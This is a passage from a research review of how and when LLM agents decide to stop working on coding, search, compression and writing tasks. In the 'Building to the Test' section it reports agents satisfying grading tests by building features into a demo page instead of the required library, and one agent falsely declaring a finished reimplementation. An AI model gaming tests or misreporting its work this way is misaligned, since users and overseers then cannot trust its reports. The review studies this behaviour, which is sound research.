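
Merouani and colleagues attribute the stops after a large gain to conservatism, meaning that the model avoids changes that might make things worse. This resembles the reason Claude Opus 4.5 gave for leaving its server alone, but here a bad suggestion can't lower the final result, because the system keeps the fastest version found at any point in the run. If the models were being cautious, they were applying a habit that makes sense in settings where a bad change can ruin good work.

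Stopping after a large gain or after several failures in a row can be rational. An agent with a reservation value tends to stop after a large gain, and repeated failures are evidence that the remaining ideas are poor. Whether the models stopped too soon depends on what they would have gained by continuing.

The study measured this by following runs to 30 distinct changes on 30 programs, each with five input sizes. The system could ask a model to continue when it tried to stop, so the later figures don't depend only on runs that the model continued unprompted. The table shows the average speedup for three of the models.

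| Changes tried | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.83 | 2.06 | 2.32 | 2.49 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.63 |
| QwQ 32B | 2.02 | 2.21 | 2.30 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.36 |

The first two models kept improving their results throughout, though by less and less. QwQ was ahead after five changes but had almost stopped improving after 20. Stopping every run after 20 changes would have lost almost none of the final speedup with QwQ and about 6% of it with Gemini. These models are old, but the pattern shows why the right time to stop depends on the agent as well as the task.

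Feedback also mattered. When the researchers hid the results of each attempt from Gemini, its speedup after 30 changes was 2.01 instead of 2.66, and the gap widened during the run. An agent that can't see whether its changes work has less to gain from continuing.

### When more work isn't worth it

The shrinking gains in the table support an objection to all of these findings. If each attempt adds less than the one before, a sensible agent should stop at some point, and a result below the best known one is not evidence of a fault. Anyone who claims that the agent stopped too early has to show that the gains from more work would have justified the extra effort.

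Whether the last five of thirty changes are worth trying depends on how often the program will run, which an agent told only to "make this faster" usually doesn't know. Thirty changes took about nine minutes per program, so the last five took about a minute and a half. They raised Gemini's average speedup from 2.58 to 2.66. For a program that originally took 3 seconds, this saves about 0.035 seconds per run, so it takes roughly 2,500 runs to make up for the time spent on the extra search. That would be a waste for a script that someone runs once, but well worth it for a library function that people call millions of times a day.

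In a more recent study, agents kept working well after their gains had become small. In *CompressionBench*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to shrink a language model to fit within a storage limit. Each agent worked on three models with two limits each, for a total of 36 eight-hour runs. The agents had to keep the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, low. The original model generated the test text, so its perplexity is effectively the lowest possible. This limits how much an agent can still improve its result, which is rare in an open-ended task.

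On average, the best agent on each task ended with a perplexity only 3.4% above the original's. In one run, three successive versions by Claude Sonnet 5.5 had perplexities of 3.2572, 3.2531 and 3.2525, compared with 3.221 for the original. In another, the fourth version by Claude Opus 5.5 had a perplexity of 2.8172, and versions five to eight all had 2.8178. Neither agent stopped at its first good result, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced four more versions without lowering its perplexity.

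Across the 36 runs, the agents asked for 301 evaluations of a complete compressed model, or about eight per run. In 79 cases where an agent had ranked two candidates with a quick local test, the full evaluation reversed the ranking 17 times, and in eight of those 17 cases the agent went back to the earlier version. The failed runs in *INFERENCEBENCH* did not test and revise their work in this way. The agents in *CompressionBench* were newer, had four times as long and received a stable score, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the change in behavior.

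An agent that keeps raising its score can do worse than a satisficer when the score covers only part of what the user wants. While Claude Opus 5.5 was improving one model's perplexity, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 88% to 72%. The agent had tested the model's answers earlier but didn't repeat the test on the last versions. A user who cared about maths would have preferred the agent to stop sooner.

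The objection is therefore sound for an agent that can gain nothing from more work, but it is a weak defence of the agents that tried one set of server settings. SMAC scored 11.53 in the same two hours in which the best agent scored 8.08, so much better scores were still possible when the agents stopped experimenting. The agents' own approach, making small adjustments to a server that already worked, had probably stopped producing gains.

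The compression runs show the same difference between a task and one way of attacking it. On the tightest limit, 8 GiB for a model with 27 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a perplexity of 3.363 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 4.283, with the same time and equipment. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 8 GiB version also had a lower perplexity than the 12 GiB versions that three other agents made from the same original. If those three agents had seen their progress level off, they would have been wrong to blame the storage limit, because a better way of encoding the model's numbers more than made up for having a third less storage.

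Restarting the same agent can also show that more improvement was possible. Merouani and colleagues found that a single run with Gemini typically reached a speedup of 2.66, while the best of five separate runs typically reached 3.54. The five runs took five times the effort, so this doesn't prove that any one of them should have continued. But it does mean that runs levelled off partly because of where they happened to start. Even when an agent correctly judges that its current approach has little left to offer, stopping can be a mistake if it has time to try another.

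## Do agents stop when a stated criterion is met?

Agents usually don't stop as soon as they meet a stated criterion. Coding agents tend to keep working long after they have written a correct solution, though they normally can't see the tests that will grade it. In a small study that let agents run the grading tests, nearly all stopped with a perfect or almost perfect score, but many had left other parts of the task undone. Agents that must collect a large number of items often end with too few.

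### Working on after the solution is correct

Cim and colleagues measured termination lag on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem. The agent decides when to submit, within a limit of 100 to 250 steps.

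To find the first correct patch in each run, the researchers ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch they had saved during that run. The table's two lag columns give medians for runs that ended with a correct patch, while the other columns cover every run that reached a correct patch at any point.

In the table, the two lag columns give medians for runs that ended with a correct patch. The other columns cover every run that reached a correct patch at any point.

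| Model and tasks | First edit already correct | Steps after first correct patch | Share of the run | Correct patch lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 82% | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 66% | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 70% | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 48% | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python | 80% | 6 | 36% | 4% |

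Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of 10 steps on the Python tasks, or 54% of the run. In runs that reached a correct patch, the agent's first edit was often correct, and the agent then kept working for a third to more than half of the run, although it could no longer improve its score.

After the first correct patch, agents spent most of their remaining steps checking their work. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took 48–63% of these steps, and reading files and reviewing changes took another 15–29%. Further edits to the source code took only 2–6%, except for one model on a harder set of tasks, where they took 19%.

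A satisficer that requires evidence before stopping would also check its result, so a lag doesn't rule out satisficing. Qwen3-Coder's 16 extra steps on the Python tasks include about ten checks, which may be reasonable if each check provides only weak evidence. Laguna's 57 extra steps include more than 30 checks but only about two further edits, which is harder to justify. It would help to also measure how long agents work after their last edit when the patch is wrong. If they work just as long as when it is correct, the lag reflects a checking routine that doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct.

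In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, a later edit broke it and the agent submitted the broken version. Stopping at the first correct patch would have raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate from 22.3% to about 24% on the tasks in nine languages, and by less than half a percentage point on the Python tasks. The extra work therefore mainly wasted effort. Late steps also take more computation than early ones, because the model has to process a longer record each time. Laguna's record on the Python tasks grew by a median of 78% after the first correct patch.

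In 3–31% of runs, depending on the model and tasks, agents also broke correct patches and then repaired them. In many of these runs, the agent probably didn't know its patch was correct, because it would then have had little reason to change it.

### What the agent could have known

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, examined what evidence agents had when they kept working. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight models on SWE-bench and noted when an agent ran the project's tests and all of them passed. The agent sees these results but not the hidden tests that determine its score, so the study can show whether agents stop once the visible tests pass.

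The paper's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, did not stop when its tests passed. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, it got passing test results in 60% of runs. It then ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them it submitted the same patch it already had when the tests passed. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, it got passing test results in 90% of runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came afterwards.

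The agent had some reason to continue after its own tests passed, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of those runs. A single pass is not enough for 95% confidence. However, the extra work rarely corrected the remaining errors. Out of every 100 mini-SWE-agent runs with a first pass, the agent later changed its patch in 13 to 20. Each change added a net 0.12 correct solutions on average, since some changes broke correct patches. The extra work therefore produced about two more correct solutions for 42% of the cost of 100 runs, so each additional solution cost as much as roughly 20 complete runs.

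Yang and colleagues calculate the success rate lost by stopping early by multiplying the share of runs that a rule would stop, the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed its patch, and the average gain per change. They applied this to a rule that stops a run once the same patch has passed twice. SWE-agent went on to change its patch in 40% of the runs the rule would have stopped, and the rule lost 2.8 percentage points. mini-SWE-agent did so in only 10%, and the rule lost 0.3 points, although the average gain per change was about the same. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping at the first pass would have raised the success rate by 1.7 points.

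The agent did some of the extra work because mini-SWE-agent's standard prompt asks it to test edge cases before it finishes. Yang and colleagues replaced that step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests pass, so the stated condition for stopping was a result the agent could see. The cost fell by only 8.4%. Work after the first pass had made up 27% of the total cost, so the instruction removed at most about a third of that work.

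They also interrupted the agent when the visible tests first passed and asked whether it wanted to submit. It said yes in 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its patch was already correct. An agent that satisficed on passing tests would have said yes nearly every time, so this is fairly good evidence that passing the visible tests is not what ends this model's runs.

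*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, appears to find the opposite, reporting that agents stop when their own tests pass. Both findings can hold if agents pass their tests several times before stopping, because the last test is then usually a pass even though the first pass didn't end the run. Some agents in *FeatureArc* also stopped after a failed test. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so a pass was very weak evidence that the hidden tests would pass. Attempts did better when the agent's tests targeted every stated requirement, but they still failed the hidden tests 45% of the time.

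Many models also have a setting for how much effort to use. An agent that stopped once it recognised success would need little extra effort at higher settings on tasks it can already solve at a low one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting, and found that higher settings still cost more. The setting behaved like a fixed multiplier on computation rather than an upper limit that the model could stay below. But the higher cost doesn't show that the agents continued past a solution, because they may have reasoned for longer before finding one.

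### When agents can run the grading tests

In SWE-bench, the agent has to guess whether it has met the criterion. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) let agents check in some runs. The study gave two commercial coding agents a working data table written for one web framework, asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for another, and scored the result with 222 tests of how the table behaves. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them whenever it liked and see which ones failed, but it could not read their code.

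Without the tests, agents stopped after implementing 148 to 189 of the 222 behaviours. Their instructions were to exit when they believed the work was complete and correct, so they stopped early because they mistakenly believed it was. The agents had written their own tests, but these didn't cover what happens when somebody clicks on the table. One agent considered testing in a real browser but decided its existing tests were sufficient.

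When agents had the tests, 11 of the 12 runs ended at 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests and stopped at 161, about where the agents without tests had stopped. No run hit a time or token limit, so every agent chose when to finish. A criterion that the agent can check therefore seems to have a large effect on where it stops.

These runs can't distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser, because 222 is both the standard and the highest possible score. An instruction to pass at least 190 tests would separate them, since a satisficer would tend to stop soon after 190. The final scores also don't show how long the agents worked after all the tests first passed.

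The tests operate a demonstration page that is supposed to use the library. In seven of the 12 runs with tests available, the agent treated the work as finished after building at least one major function, such as sorting, directly into the page and leaving the library's version unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code, whereas the same change broke 12 of the 29 in a run by Claude Opus 4.7. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, although the agent's completion declaration described a finished reimplementation.

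Claude Opus 4.7 did this less often, in two of six runs compared with five of six for GPT-5.5. But it also dropped work that the tests didn't measure. In its three runs without access to the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own each time and prepared the library for publication, but it did neither in its six runs with access.

The agents seem to have satisficed on the part of the task they could check. The written instructions required a reusable library in every run, and in half of the runs with tests they also warned the agent not to treat the tests as the goal. Seven of the 12 runs therefore stopped prematurely by the full criterion, although they scored almost perfectly on the tests. With three runs per agent and set of instructions, the study can show that this happens but not how often.

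### Stopping short of a count

A count is a simpler criterion than a working library. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark in which an agent must collect N distinct items that a verifier accepts, such as 50 files in a software project that match a description. Each item is easy to find or process, so failures should mostly come from agents stopping too early.

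PushBench counts a *false completion* when the agent declares the task complete with fewer than N accepted items. It counts "premature stopping" when the agent stops working or asks the user a question before reaching N, without claiming to have finished. Both are premature stopping in the wider sense of ending a run before the criterion is met. The benchmark also records runs that use up their budget.

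Many agents succeeded when N was 10 but never when it was 50 or 100. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, each succeeded on seven of nine tasks at N = 50 but only three at N = 100. A checklist in the prompt telling the agent to track accepted items and the number remaining did not change these totals. Both models are now several versions old.

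Part of this fall can be explained without a loss of persistence. If an agent has a 7 in 9 chance of collecting 50 items and the next 50 are equally difficult, its chance of collecting 100 is about 60%, or between five and six successes in nine. The agent succeeded only three times, but with nine tasks the difference could be chance. The success counts also don't show whether the failed runs ended because the agent stopped or because it hit a limit.

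Cai and colleagues examined the failures more closely in agents they built themselves. They compared three *controllers*, programs that sit between the agent and the task. The standard controller lets the agent end its run at any time. The second blocks every attempt to end the run before the verifier has accepted N items. The third does the same and also tracks progress. The table gives success rates over 36 tasks, with N between 10 and 100. Native and LangGraph are two ways of building the agent.

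| Model | Standard | Blocks early endings | Also tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, native | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, native | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, native | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% |

Preventing agents from stopping early helped little because in many runs they kept resubmitting the same items. Under the standard controller, GPT-4.1 mini with LangGraph never ended a run early. It used up its budget in 92% of runs, and 87% of its submissions were items it had already submitted. GPT-5.4 with LangGraph stopped early in 58% of runs, but forcing it to continue mostly led to more duplicate submissions.

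In a second set of tasks, the agent had to process a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a data file or correcting a record. With the native set-up, GPT-5.4 ended 46% of these runs early under the standard controller and ran out of budget in the rest. When the controller blocked early endings, the model ran out of budget every time. It completed no jobs either way, even though some tasks required only three. It therefore seems to have had trouble with the procedure for doing and submitting a job as well as with persistence. Tracking which jobs were pending, attempted and finished raised its success rate to 25%.

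On the search tasks, the tracking controller removes duplicates before they reach the verifier. If the agent repeats a search, the controller moves it on to the next page of results. Cai and colleagues tested the controller's features separately with GPT-4.1 and LangGraph. Blocking early endings gave a success rate of 39%, and removing duplicates did no better. Remembering which pages the agent had read raised it to 44%. The full controller reached 72% by also keeping a list of items from the search results that could still be submitted. The controller was therefore doing some of the collecting itself, so the gain doesn't show that the agent became more persistent.

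Larger targets also came with fewer steps per item. The agents had 30 steps to find 10 items and 180 to find 100, or 3 steps per item versus 1.8. They could submit several items in one step, but a run at N = 100 still left less room for wasted effort. The effect of target size alone is therefore unclear.

An agent that stops at 70 items when the target is 100 has not satisficed on the stated criterion. It may have lost count, given up, or in effect lowered its aspiration level to 70. PushBench can't show whether an agent satisfices at the target, because it ends the run as soon as the agent gets there. If the target is 50, an agent that would have stopped there by itself looks the same as one that would have continued to 80.

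### When the agent is told when to stop

Zhang and colleagues also tested a condition for giving up on a search tool that sometimes returned only useless results. To learn how an agent judged a result, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy for a one-word verdict, which the original agent never saw. When the tool was failing, the models they questioned called its results useless 97–100% of the time.

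The agents rarely stopped searching after judging five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B answered the question at that point on only 1 of 292 occasions, and otherwise kept searching until its budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on 1 of 284. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right 114 times, so it often could have stopped and answered correctly.

An agent might reasonably continue if it expects later searches to succeed, so the researchers asked the copies to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

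The researchers then added a rule to the prompt telling the agent to stop searching after five consecutive useless results and answer from its own knowledge. They tested whether agents followed the rule by taking the chance that an agent answered at a given step when every result so far had been useless, and subtracting the chance at the same step when an earlier result had been useful.

| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced by the harness |
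|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

A positive number means that a run of useless results made the agent more likely to answer. With the rule in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it. The other two models often answered early, whatever they had judged. The three smaller models didn't follow the evidence even when shown a running count of the results they had judged useless, so losing count doesn't explain their behavior.

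A stated budget had a clearer effect on timing, because the smaller models then mostly waited for the deadline, wherever it was, and responded to it more than to their judgments of the evidence. Their overall success rates also rose, from 19% to 33% for Qwen2.5-7B, because they now answered before the run ended.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that stopped partly based on the evidence without any prompting, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the harness would have made it answer.

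The rule in this study is about abandoning a failing tool, so the study doesn't directly test what agents do after succeeding. But it shows that an agent can recognise that a stated stopping condition holds and still carry on. Termination lag may have the same cause. A coding agent that keeps testing a correct patch may doubt the patch, or it may have judged the patch correct and failed to act on that judgment. Run length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but better tests would help only an agent that doubts its patch.

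### A target that the rules put out of reach

Sometimes an agent should stop before it reaches its target. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office jobs, such as processing invoices or refunds. The goal was to complete 100% of a short queue, but the rules required the agent to set one item aside, so a correct run ended at 80–90%. The agent had a tool that would have completed that item, but the rules forbade using it. In some versions of the jobs, a message told the agent that using the tool would count towards the target.

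The agents followed the rules in all 840 runs and never used the forbidden tool. In 30 runs, the agent learned that the tool would count while the item was still open, and it set the item aside anyway. With 95% confidence, the true rate of forbidden tool use is below about 5% in each group of runs.

In these runs, the agents stopped short of the stated target because they treated the rules as more important than reaching it. They had not mistaken the result for success or given up through lack of effort. They also completed the rest of the queue, which an agent with a pure pass/fail payoff would have no reason to do once the target was out of reach, so each item seems to have mattered separately.

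This was an easy case because the prompt explained exactly what to do with the blocked item. An agent that has to discover for itself that a target is unattainable might search until its budget runs out. When the reasoning setting was raised from low to maximum, the agents thought for longer, producing about three-quarters more output tokens, but made almost the same number of tool calls.

### The missing experiment

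A literature search found no experiment that randomly assigns different numerical targets for the same task, so the direct test of satisficing seems to be missing. PushBench comes close because it varies the target, but it also changes the budget and stops the agent at N. *Building to the Test* compares agents that can check their work with agents that can't, but keeps the standard the same. Yang and colleagues changed the finishing condition itself by telling their agent to submit once its tests passed, but that condition is either met or not, so there was no lower or higher standard to compare.

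PushBench would be fairly easy to adapt. A researcher could keep the project, item description and budget the same, choose N at random from 10, 25 and 50 for each run, and let the agent decide when to finish, including whether to continue past N. The agent would need to see how many of its items had been accepted, so that it didn't stop too early or too late because it had lost count.

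## What makes agents stop sooner or later?

An agent's training shapes its stopping habits, and changes to its instructions or harness can make it stop sooner or later in a particular run. A change that keeps an agent working may raise its aspiration level, improve its knowledge of its progress, or only delay the stop. In the last case, the agent may have nothing useful left to do. When PushBench's controllers blocked early endings, for instance, GPT-5.4 mostly submitted duplicates.

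### Rewards for passing and charges for length

Developers often train language models on maths and programming problems with a *pass/fail reward*, which is 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. The language model gets no extra reward for improving an answer that already passes, so threshold models predict that it will stop there if effort carries even a slight penalty.

However, a pass/fail reward can encourage more work if effort isn't penalised. Suppose a model can write a solution in 4,000 tokens that passes 90% of the time, or use 10,000 tokens, including some checks, and pass 97% of the time. The longer approach gets a higher average reward, so training should favour it. This may be one reason coding agents keep checking patches that are already correct.

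A *length penalty* deducts a small amount from the reward for each token. The table shows the average reward for each approach at three penalty levels.

| Charge per 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two approaches earn the same reward when the penalty is about 0.012, so a small change near that point can switch which one the model learns. The penalty makes the model accept a 10% chance of failure instead of 3%. This lowers the amount of evidence it needs before stopping, but doesn't change what counts as a pass. The model will probably stop too early more often as a result.

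A model that has learned to be brief may also stay brief on tasks where brevity hurts its results. For example, it might pass a harder task 50% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 90% of the time with 10,000. Even with a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the longer approach scores 0.40 and the shorter one 0.30.

Most experiments with length penalties measure how long a model reasons before it gives a single answer, not when an agent ends a run of many steps. The two can change separately. In the office-work study, for example, a higher reasoning setting made GPT-5.6 think for longer but barely changed its number of tool calls. A penalty that shortens a model's reasoning might also not change how many experiments it runs.

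*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) comes closer to the question because it trains agents that work in many steps to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time, counting the time each action takes. In the example, the short approach earns 0.225 per thousand tokens and the long one 0.097, so this aim favours brevity more strongly than a penalty of 0.05 does. The long approach would earn reward faster only if starting each task took as much time as writing about 73,000 tokens. But an agent trained this way may also finish sooner by choosing faster actions, such as fitting a smaller model, without changing its standard for stopping.

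The paper also describes an earlier project that trained a small language model on similar tasks and had to correct a bias towards faster solutions. The bias arose because the training procedure updated the model while other runs were still in progress, and results from quick runs arrived first. Developers could therefore teach an agent to hurry without penalizing it for taking time. AI companies rarely disclose the rewards they use, so outsiders can't check how much of this applies to commercial agents.

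### Misjudged work and human habits

An agent might also stop at the wrong time because it misjudges how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required a search tool, SWE-bench problems and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one step by step. At every step, they asked the same model either to give a range for the remaining effort or to declare the task impossible.

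In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated the remaining effort more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a run would succeed.

This optimism better explains why agents persist with hopeless tasks than why they stop early, since an agent that thinks it has nearly succeeded has a reason to continue. On an open-ended task, the agent instead needs to estimate how much its result could still improve. Claude Opus 4.5 apparently got that estimate wrong in Hume's test. Lin and colleagues didn't ask for this estimate, and because they questioned replayed copies, we don't know whether the working agents considered the remaining effort at all.

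Agents may also have little sense of elapsed time. A command that trains a model for an hour may add only a few lines to the record the agent reads, while a minute of file searches may add several pages. *Timely Machine* (2026) therefore gives models a timer they must consult to avoid running out of time.

Giving agents a clock doesn't always keep them from stopping early, though. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two agents through long research projects with limits on tokens, computing and time. The agents could check all three limits at any moment, but both left more than half of their token budget unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed its approach after that, although it had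 110 hours left.

The researchers think the agents misjudged what they could do in an hour because they learned from human data but work very differently from people. An agent can write in minutes what might take a person a day, so if it uses human standards to judge how much work is enough, it will stop with most of its time left. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two runs, and the study didn't test it against others, such as that the agent with the rejected paper may have given up.

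Two studies found that the stated time limit affects how agents work. If agents only imitated human work patterns, it should make little difference.

### Time limits and budget displays

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested agents on 29 machine learning competitions originally held for people. In one experiment, they gave the same agent almost identical instructions with different time limits. The quality of its work after the same number of hours varied considerably with the limit it had been given, so the limit affected how the agent worked long before time ran out.

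In this experiment, the agent's pace depended on whether it knew how much time it had. The results don't show when it would have stopped, because the harness prompted it to continue whenever it tried to finish.

The researchers also ran agents that could finish early. On average, these agents used much less than their stated limit of 12 hours. Their instructions required one full training run and forbade another once it had succeeded, so most of the unused time may reflect compliance with those instructions rather than satisficing.

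Giving agents a way to check the time seemed to help in 24-hour runs. Agents with a tool that reported remaining time and hardware use beat 70.5% of the human entries on average, compared with 65.3% without it. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the hardware information may account for some of the difference. Unrequested reminders of the elapsed time, sent by the harness at four points during the run, lowered the average from 69.3% to 63.9%, perhaps because they distracted the agent.

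*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, examined agents that decide when to finish. The researchers varied Claude Opus 5.5's time limit but kept the task and tools the same. The model read its deadline early in the run and paced its work to fit. With a four-hour limit, it stopped sooner, often after about an hour on an aircraft design task.

So the stated limit affected when the model stopped, even though it didn't use all its time. The model may have treated the limit as a hint about how much work the user expected, in which case the limit changed its standard for stopping as well as its knowledge of the time available. Using the remaining hours would probably have raised its score. When the researchers ran six models at a range of shorter limits, each doubling of the time raised the Claude models' scores by about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest.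 But with extra time, some agents on the aircraft task worked past their best design and submitted a worse one.

A budget can also consist of tool calls. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. When the limit on each tool was raised from 10 calls to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches rose only from 8 to about 14, and its accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. According to the researchers, the agent often stopped because it judged that it had a sufficient answer or was stuck, unaware of how much budget remained.

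They then added a display that showed the agent its used and remaining calls after every tool result. With a limit of 100 calls, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10, it reached 12.8%, about the same as the original agent with 100. This cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. Two other models also improved on the same questions, by 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points.

The display showed the agent its remaining resources but not whether its answer was right. It also included an instruction to make the best use of those resources, and the agent received advice at the start on how to search with different budgets. Some of the gain may come from this advice rather than from the numbers. Testing the agent with the numbers alone would separate the two effects.

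Liu and colleagues also tried telling the agent to keep searching each time it proposed an answer. This made the agent stop later and improved accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off. With the budget display, accuracy kept rising beyond that point.

The full system, BATS, adds a step that checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question and decides whether to accept it, investigate further or try a different approach. This step also gives the agent information about its progress. Even after an answer passes the check, BATS can use the remaining budget for new attempts, and a language model picks the best of the verified answers at the end, whereas a satisficer would submit the first one.

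### Asking for more effort

Asking an agent for better work may be the simplest way to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Every prompt described a competition, and half also stressed that the competition was important and that the model had to do well. Three other language models compared the resulting texts without being shown which prompt had produced each one.

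The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The judges preferred the text written with the plea 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. That share ranged from 61.8% for translations to 84.0% for essays. The models therefore don't do their best work by default, even on a task that takes a single response.

The plea also made the texts longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But a separate model that scored particular qualities rated the essays higher for depth of argument and the translations higher for fluency, so the improvement wasn't only due to length.

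The same study offered the models outcomes they seemed to prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94.4% accuracy. They then told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. The judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations showed a reliable improvement.

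Threshold models predict that a larger payoff will justify more work. In this study, naming a payoff that a model prefers had no measurable effect, while asking for good work had a large one. The plea seems to have raised the standard the models were writing to, so it is the clearest case of a changed aspiration level among these interventions. But the models wrote a single text each time, without tools or feedback, so the study doesn't show whether a plea would make an agent run more experiments. *INFERENCEBENCH*'s structured prompt helped in a different way, by telling Claude Opus 4.7 how to organise its experiments, and almost quadrupled its score.

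Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question. They also correlated moderately with another model's rating of the effort in the finished work, at 0.31 for ratings made before the task and 0.44 for those made afterwards. The correlation with length was lower, between 0.18 and 0.30.

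These correlations don't show that low motivation caused low effort. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, and the low-rated tasks included counting from one to a billion. A model may both rate this task low and give an incomplete answer because the task is impossible. A correlation across repeated attempts at one task would be better evidence.

The researchers also told models that the task was meaningless, or that it was too difficult and there was no point in trying hard. These prompts reduced the length, quality and apparent effort of the models' work. Prompts meant to motivate the models, such as one promising a $1,000 reward, raised their ratings but didn't consistently improve their work. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that offers of preferred outcomes have little effect.

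A prompt that calls effort pointless could lower the model's aspiration level or its estimate of how much further work would help. It is also close to an instruction to do less, so a model could comply without any loss of motivation. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the model a fixed target and record whether it stops before reaching the target or stops sooner than usual after reaching it.

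### Letting agents give up

An agent that is stuck can save effort by quitting, but only if it can tell that it is stuck. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make this easier. In one, they added an *exit prompt* telling the agent that it could end the run. In the other, they had the same model decide whether to stop in a separate check after every step. The table shows success rates on 134 simulated household tasks, with the average number of steps in brackets.

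| Model | No exit option | Exit prompt | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% (33.4) | 14.2% (15.9) | 20.9% (9.6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% (19.0) | 61.2% (13.8) | 70.2% (13.4) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% (34.8) | 14.9% (23.9) | 11.2% (24.9) |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% (25.9) | 31.3% (17.4) | 57.5% (20.5) |

The exit prompt cut Mistral 24B's success rate almost in half, although Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor. The separate check did much better with that model, but in a different simulated world it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%.

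Runs in these environments end as soon as the agent completes the task, so the savings come only from agents that quit before succeeding. Many of these agents would have succeeded if they had continued. The exit prompt allowed agents to stop but gave them no new information about their progress. The separate check had the same model review the same record, so it too mainly changed when agents stopped.

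Requiring both signals before stopping was usually safer but saved fewer steps. With Llama 3.1 70B, success on the household tasks rose to 80.6%. That is six more tasks than without an exit option, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

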